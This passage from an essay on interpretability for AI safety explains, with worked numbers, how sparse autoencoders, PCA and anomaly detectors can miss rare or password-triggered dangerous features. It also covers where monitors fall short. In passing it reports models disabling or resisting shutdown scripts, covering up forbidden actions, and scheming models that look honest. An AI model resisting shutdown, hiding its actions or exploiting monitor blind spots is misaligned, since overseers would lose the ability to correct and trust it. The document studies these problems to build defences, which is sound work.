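A readable component isn't always evidence of a problem. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warn against reading too much into them, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies. To establish a problem, researchers also have to show that the component affects the model's behavior in the situation they are concerned about.

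We can work out how much a failed search should reassure anyone. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem. If it does, their dictionary has a latent for it 60% of the time, and they recognise that latent half the time. They would therefore find an existing problem 30% of the time and miss it 70% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a problem is

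(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%.

To get it down to about 0.1%, they would have to find an existing problem 99% of the time. They can't tell from the fraction of variance explained how close they are to that 99%.

Ruling out one explanation of one behaviour is easier than showing that something dangerous is absent. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the model in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is good evidence that a drive for self-preservation didn't cause the behaviour, and it required no decomposition. But it doesn't extend to other models. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally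 resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### A direction active on one token in a million

Consider a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, scaled so that the average squared length of an activation is also 4,096. A dangerous feature has its own direction, v. It is active on one token in a million, always with strength 10. By the formula for two groups in the previous section, it adds about

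0.000001 × 10² = 0.0001

to the variance along its direction. The average direction has a variance of 1.

Suppose the last 2,000 principal components each have a variance of about 0.01 on ordinary text, and v, the direction of the dangerous feature, lies in the space they span. A truncated PCA that drops these components still explains 99.5% of the variance. It loses the dangerous feature completely, but the feature raises the unexplained share by only 0.0000024 percentage points. Whether PCA keeps or drops v depends almost entirely on how much activations on ordinary text vary in that direction.

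Full PCA keeps all the components, so its reconstruction includes the feature, but probably no single component represents it. The ordinary variances of those 2,000 components are likely to differ by much more than the 1% that the feature adds, so the ordinary variances determine the components' directions. If v is spread evenly over the components, the feature changes each score by only about 0.22, and the scores already vary by about 0.1 on ordinary text, so no single score looks remarkable.

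**A sparse autoencoder.** Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 5 and scaled activations in the way described above. If v is perpendicular to everything else, a latent for it would reduce the training loss by

(10 − 2.5)² = 56

each time the feature is active, or by 0.000056 per token on average. A much weaker feature, with a strength of 3, would reduce the loss more than four times as much if it were active on one token in a thousand. A feature weaker than 2.5 would never reduce the loss, however common it was.

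Learning the dangerous feature therefore reduces an autoencoder's training loss very little, though the autoencoder may still learn it if it has spare latents. It also can't learn a feature that never appears in its training text, and the chance that this one never appears in a sample of a million tokens is 37%. If the feature responds to a secret password, ordinary text may not contain that password.

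Both methods can therefore have excellent coverage while missing the feature. The replacement loss has the same weakness because it is also an average over tokens. The error is easier to see on the dangerous token, where the truncated PCA leaves 2.9% of the squared length unexplained instead of the usual 0.5%.

### How common must a concept be to get its own latent?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's chance of having its own latent depends on the concept's frequency. They looked for latents for individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in three dictionaries of different sizes. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

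The number of working latents mattered more than the nominal size of the dictionary. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The last column of the table gives the result of this division as a simple estimate of that frequency.

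| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Working latents | Frequency for about an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, the dangerous feature in the example would have roughly even odds of getting a latent in the smallest dictionary and better odds in the largest. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents. The autoencoder would also need to train on 100 billion tokens for the concept to appear 100 times.

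A dictionary can lack latents for even familiar concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several related latents may express it together. For example, a London borough without its own latent might appear as a combination of the latents for "London" and "local government". That would preserve some of the information, but an investigator looking for a single latent labelled as that borough would not find one.

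A latent counted as dead may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. If a latent responds to a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, there is a 90% chance that it won't be active in a sample of 10 million. An investigator who discards the dead latents could therefore discard one that responds to something rare and dangerous.

These measurements used mostly harmless concepts with short names, from a model released in early 2024. Newer evidence, such as the 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, also indicates that rare features are most likely to be missing. Nanda and colleagues also note that larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error.

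An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still miss almost all of the features. Suppose a model has a billion perpendicular features of equal strength, and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in a language. The 10 million most common features are 1% of the total but account for 78% of all occurrences. An autoencoder that learned only these would explain about 78% of the squared length of the activations and miss 99% of the features.

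*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) makes the same point about the replacement loss. An autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat.

### How little could safely stay unexplained?

An incomplete decomposition could rule out a danger if researchers could prove that the unexplained part of the activation is too small to cause it. Let r be the length of this unexplained part, the reconstruction error, on a token. Suppose moving the activation by one unit in any direction changes the log-odds of a harmful action by at most G. The unexplained part can then change the log-odds by at most G · r.

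Take G = 0.5 and the same 4,096-dimensional stream, where a typical activation has a length of 64. The dangerous feature, at strength 10, could add 5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 150. If an autoencoder leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained, r is

64 × √0.2 = 28.6,

and the error could multiply the odds by 1.6 million. This bound is far too loose to rule anything out.

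To keep the change in log-odds below 1, r has to be below 2, so the decomposition must explain at least 99.9% of the squared length. It must do this on every token, because an average would allow a large error on a rare token. The autoencoders discussed earlier explain far less than this outside the dominant direction.

The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that the whole error points in the most harmful direction. A better bound would account for which directions later layers respond to. But establishing those sensitivities for all the inputs that matter, including ones unlike any in the tests, requires knowing a good deal about the rest of the model. Circuit completeness scores don't solve this problem, because they only measure how much influence passes through the error on the prompts chosen for testing.

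### Detecting anything unusual

Another approach is to give up on naming the danger and look for activations that differ from normal ones. A standard way to do this uses all the principal components. Researchers collect activations from text they trust, run PCA on them, and give each new activation the score

D² = Σₖ [uₖ · (x − x̄)]² / λₖ.

Each term is the squared score on one component divided by that component's normal variance λₖ. A deviation of a given size therefore adds more to D² in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. The square root, D, is the Mahalanobis distance.

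If normal activations follow a multivariate Gaussian, D² averages 4,096 in this example, with a standard deviation of about 90. The dangerous feature lies in a direction where the normal variance is only 0.01, so it adds 100/0.01 = 10,000 to D², which is over 100 standard deviations. A detector that used only the first 2,096 components would miss it. The components that contribute least to reconstruction are the most sensitive to this feature, which is a strong reason to keep full PCA even though nobody can interpret it.

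The method does much worse when the feature lies along a direction that varies a lot in normal text. If the variance there is 1, the feature adds only 100 to D², which is about one standard deviation of D² on normal text. With a threshold that produces one false alarm per 1,000 normal tokens, the detector would catch under 3% of the dangerous tokens. A probe trained on that direction alone would miss almost none of them, because the feature is ten standard deviations from normal along it. Searching every direction at once can detect a danger that nobody has described, but it adds the normal variation of 4,095 irrelevant directions to the score.

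False alarms are a serious problem for any rare danger. If one token in a million is dangerous, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 normal tokens would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous token, even if it caught them all. In the harder case above, where it catches under 3% of dangerous tokens, there would be about 40,000 false alarms for every real detection.

The theoretical threshold also fails when PCA has too little data. If researchers estimate the components from 50,000 tokens, the average D² of new but normal activations rises from 4,096 to about 4,460, and most of these activations would exceed the threshold. Real activations also have more extreme values than a bell curve. Researchers therefore have to set the threshold using normal text that they kept out of the PCA sample.

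An autoencoder can also serve as an anomaly detector, most simply by raising an alarm when a normally inactive latent becomes active. The latent's description then saves the investigator much of the work. But if the dictionary has no latent for the dangerous feature, most of the signal ends up in the reconstruction error. With 20% of the squared length unexplained, the error normally has a squared length of about 820, and the dangerous feature could add as much as 100. This 12% increase may be hard to notice if the error already varies from token to token. Computing D² on the error vector should help, because it would again give more weight to the directions where the error is normally small.

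No anomaly detector distinguishes strange from dangerous. Gibberish or an unfamiliar language could raise an alarm, while a harmful plan made of ordinary concepts might not. The detector also treats whatever is in its reference text as normal, so it can miss a problem that was already present there. If the dangerous feature is active on 1% of the reference tokens, it adds nearly 1 to the variance along v, and its contribution to D² falls from 10,000 to 98.

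A long period without alarms gives some reassurance. If a detector always catches a given kind of event and raises no alarm on n independent tokens, researchers can be 95% confident that the event occurs on fewer than 3/n of tokens, or three in a billion after a billion tokens. But this limit applies only to text of the same kind as the text tested. In a reply to Cammarata, testingthewaters lists inputs on which researchers should still test how readable neurons are, including jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour. Someone trying to misuse a model can choose such inputs deliberately, so their frequency in ordinary text is a poor measure of the risk.

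### Should researchers still aim for a complete account?

A complete and legible account of a model would leave no unexplained part to guess about. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether such an account is achievable and whether safety depends on it.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI work on TopK autoencoders described earlier, argues for trying. Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts just like an honest one, and Gao thinks they are much easier to tell apart if researchers understand the mechanism. Gao also expects a safety method to last longer if researchers know why it works, because otherwise it can stop working without warning when models change.

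The evidence for progress comes mainly from small circuits. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so in new models trained to have sparse connections, which is easier than explaining an existing model. Gao hopes to extend the method to existing models and considers a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, a plausible goal. He also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests.

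One reply to Gao's essay argues that answering even a single question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter thinks no human could do this, because the model contains too much detail. Arguments that fall short of certainty can also fail, because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which is called self-repair. If two components can each produce a harmful output, disabling either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither can produce it.

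In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. They point out that dictionary methods still have significant reconstruction error, with no sign that it will go away. They think networks have some legible structure that explains the main causes of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. They are willing to ignore the messy part or limit its effect, and to accept an incomplete understanding.

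Nanda and colleagues also think research should be judged by its results on practical tasks, such as uncovering a model's hidden goal, not by reconstruction error. They ask what anyone could learn about an autoencoder's abilities from a lower but still nonzero error. The rare-direction example supports them, since a small average error doesn't reveal what is missing. But success on a practical task has a similar limit, because an auditor who finds one planted goal may still miss a different one. In an interview on the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he didn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

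In the comments on the DeepMind essay, one commenter prefers scientific approaches that, if they work, let researchers know in advance that they have worked. Another replies that existing approaches could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. A detector that catches half of all problems is useful for reducing risk, but much less useful for knowing beforehand that a model is safe.

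Cammarata is more hopeful about a full account built on the network's own neurons. But 2–4% of neuron poles remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles, so roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles would be unexplained. Understanding each neuron separately also doesn't rule out a harmful computation that many neurons carry out together.

Anthropic, long the best-known advocate of full decomposition, has also changed its priorities. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but as of December 3, 2026, it gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, and the need for practical tools has grown. Models have taken harmful actions and tried to cover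 up forbidden ones, and investigators want to know why.

Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, finding nothing suspicious in the text is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

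*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that judging interpretability by practical results will crowd out work that produces understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as an example of tools that fall short on both practical results and understanding, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. Barez and colleagues also warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Lindsey's caution about the monitors is consistent with both concerns.

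An unreliable monitor can still be useful alongside others if they fail in different situations. If three monitors each miss 20% of dangerous events and their failures are independent, all three miss the same event only 0.8% of the time. If their failures overlap, the figure could be as high as 20%. Two monitors that read the same autoencoder's latents would both miss a concept that the dictionary lacks, but a distance score on the full activation might still detect it.
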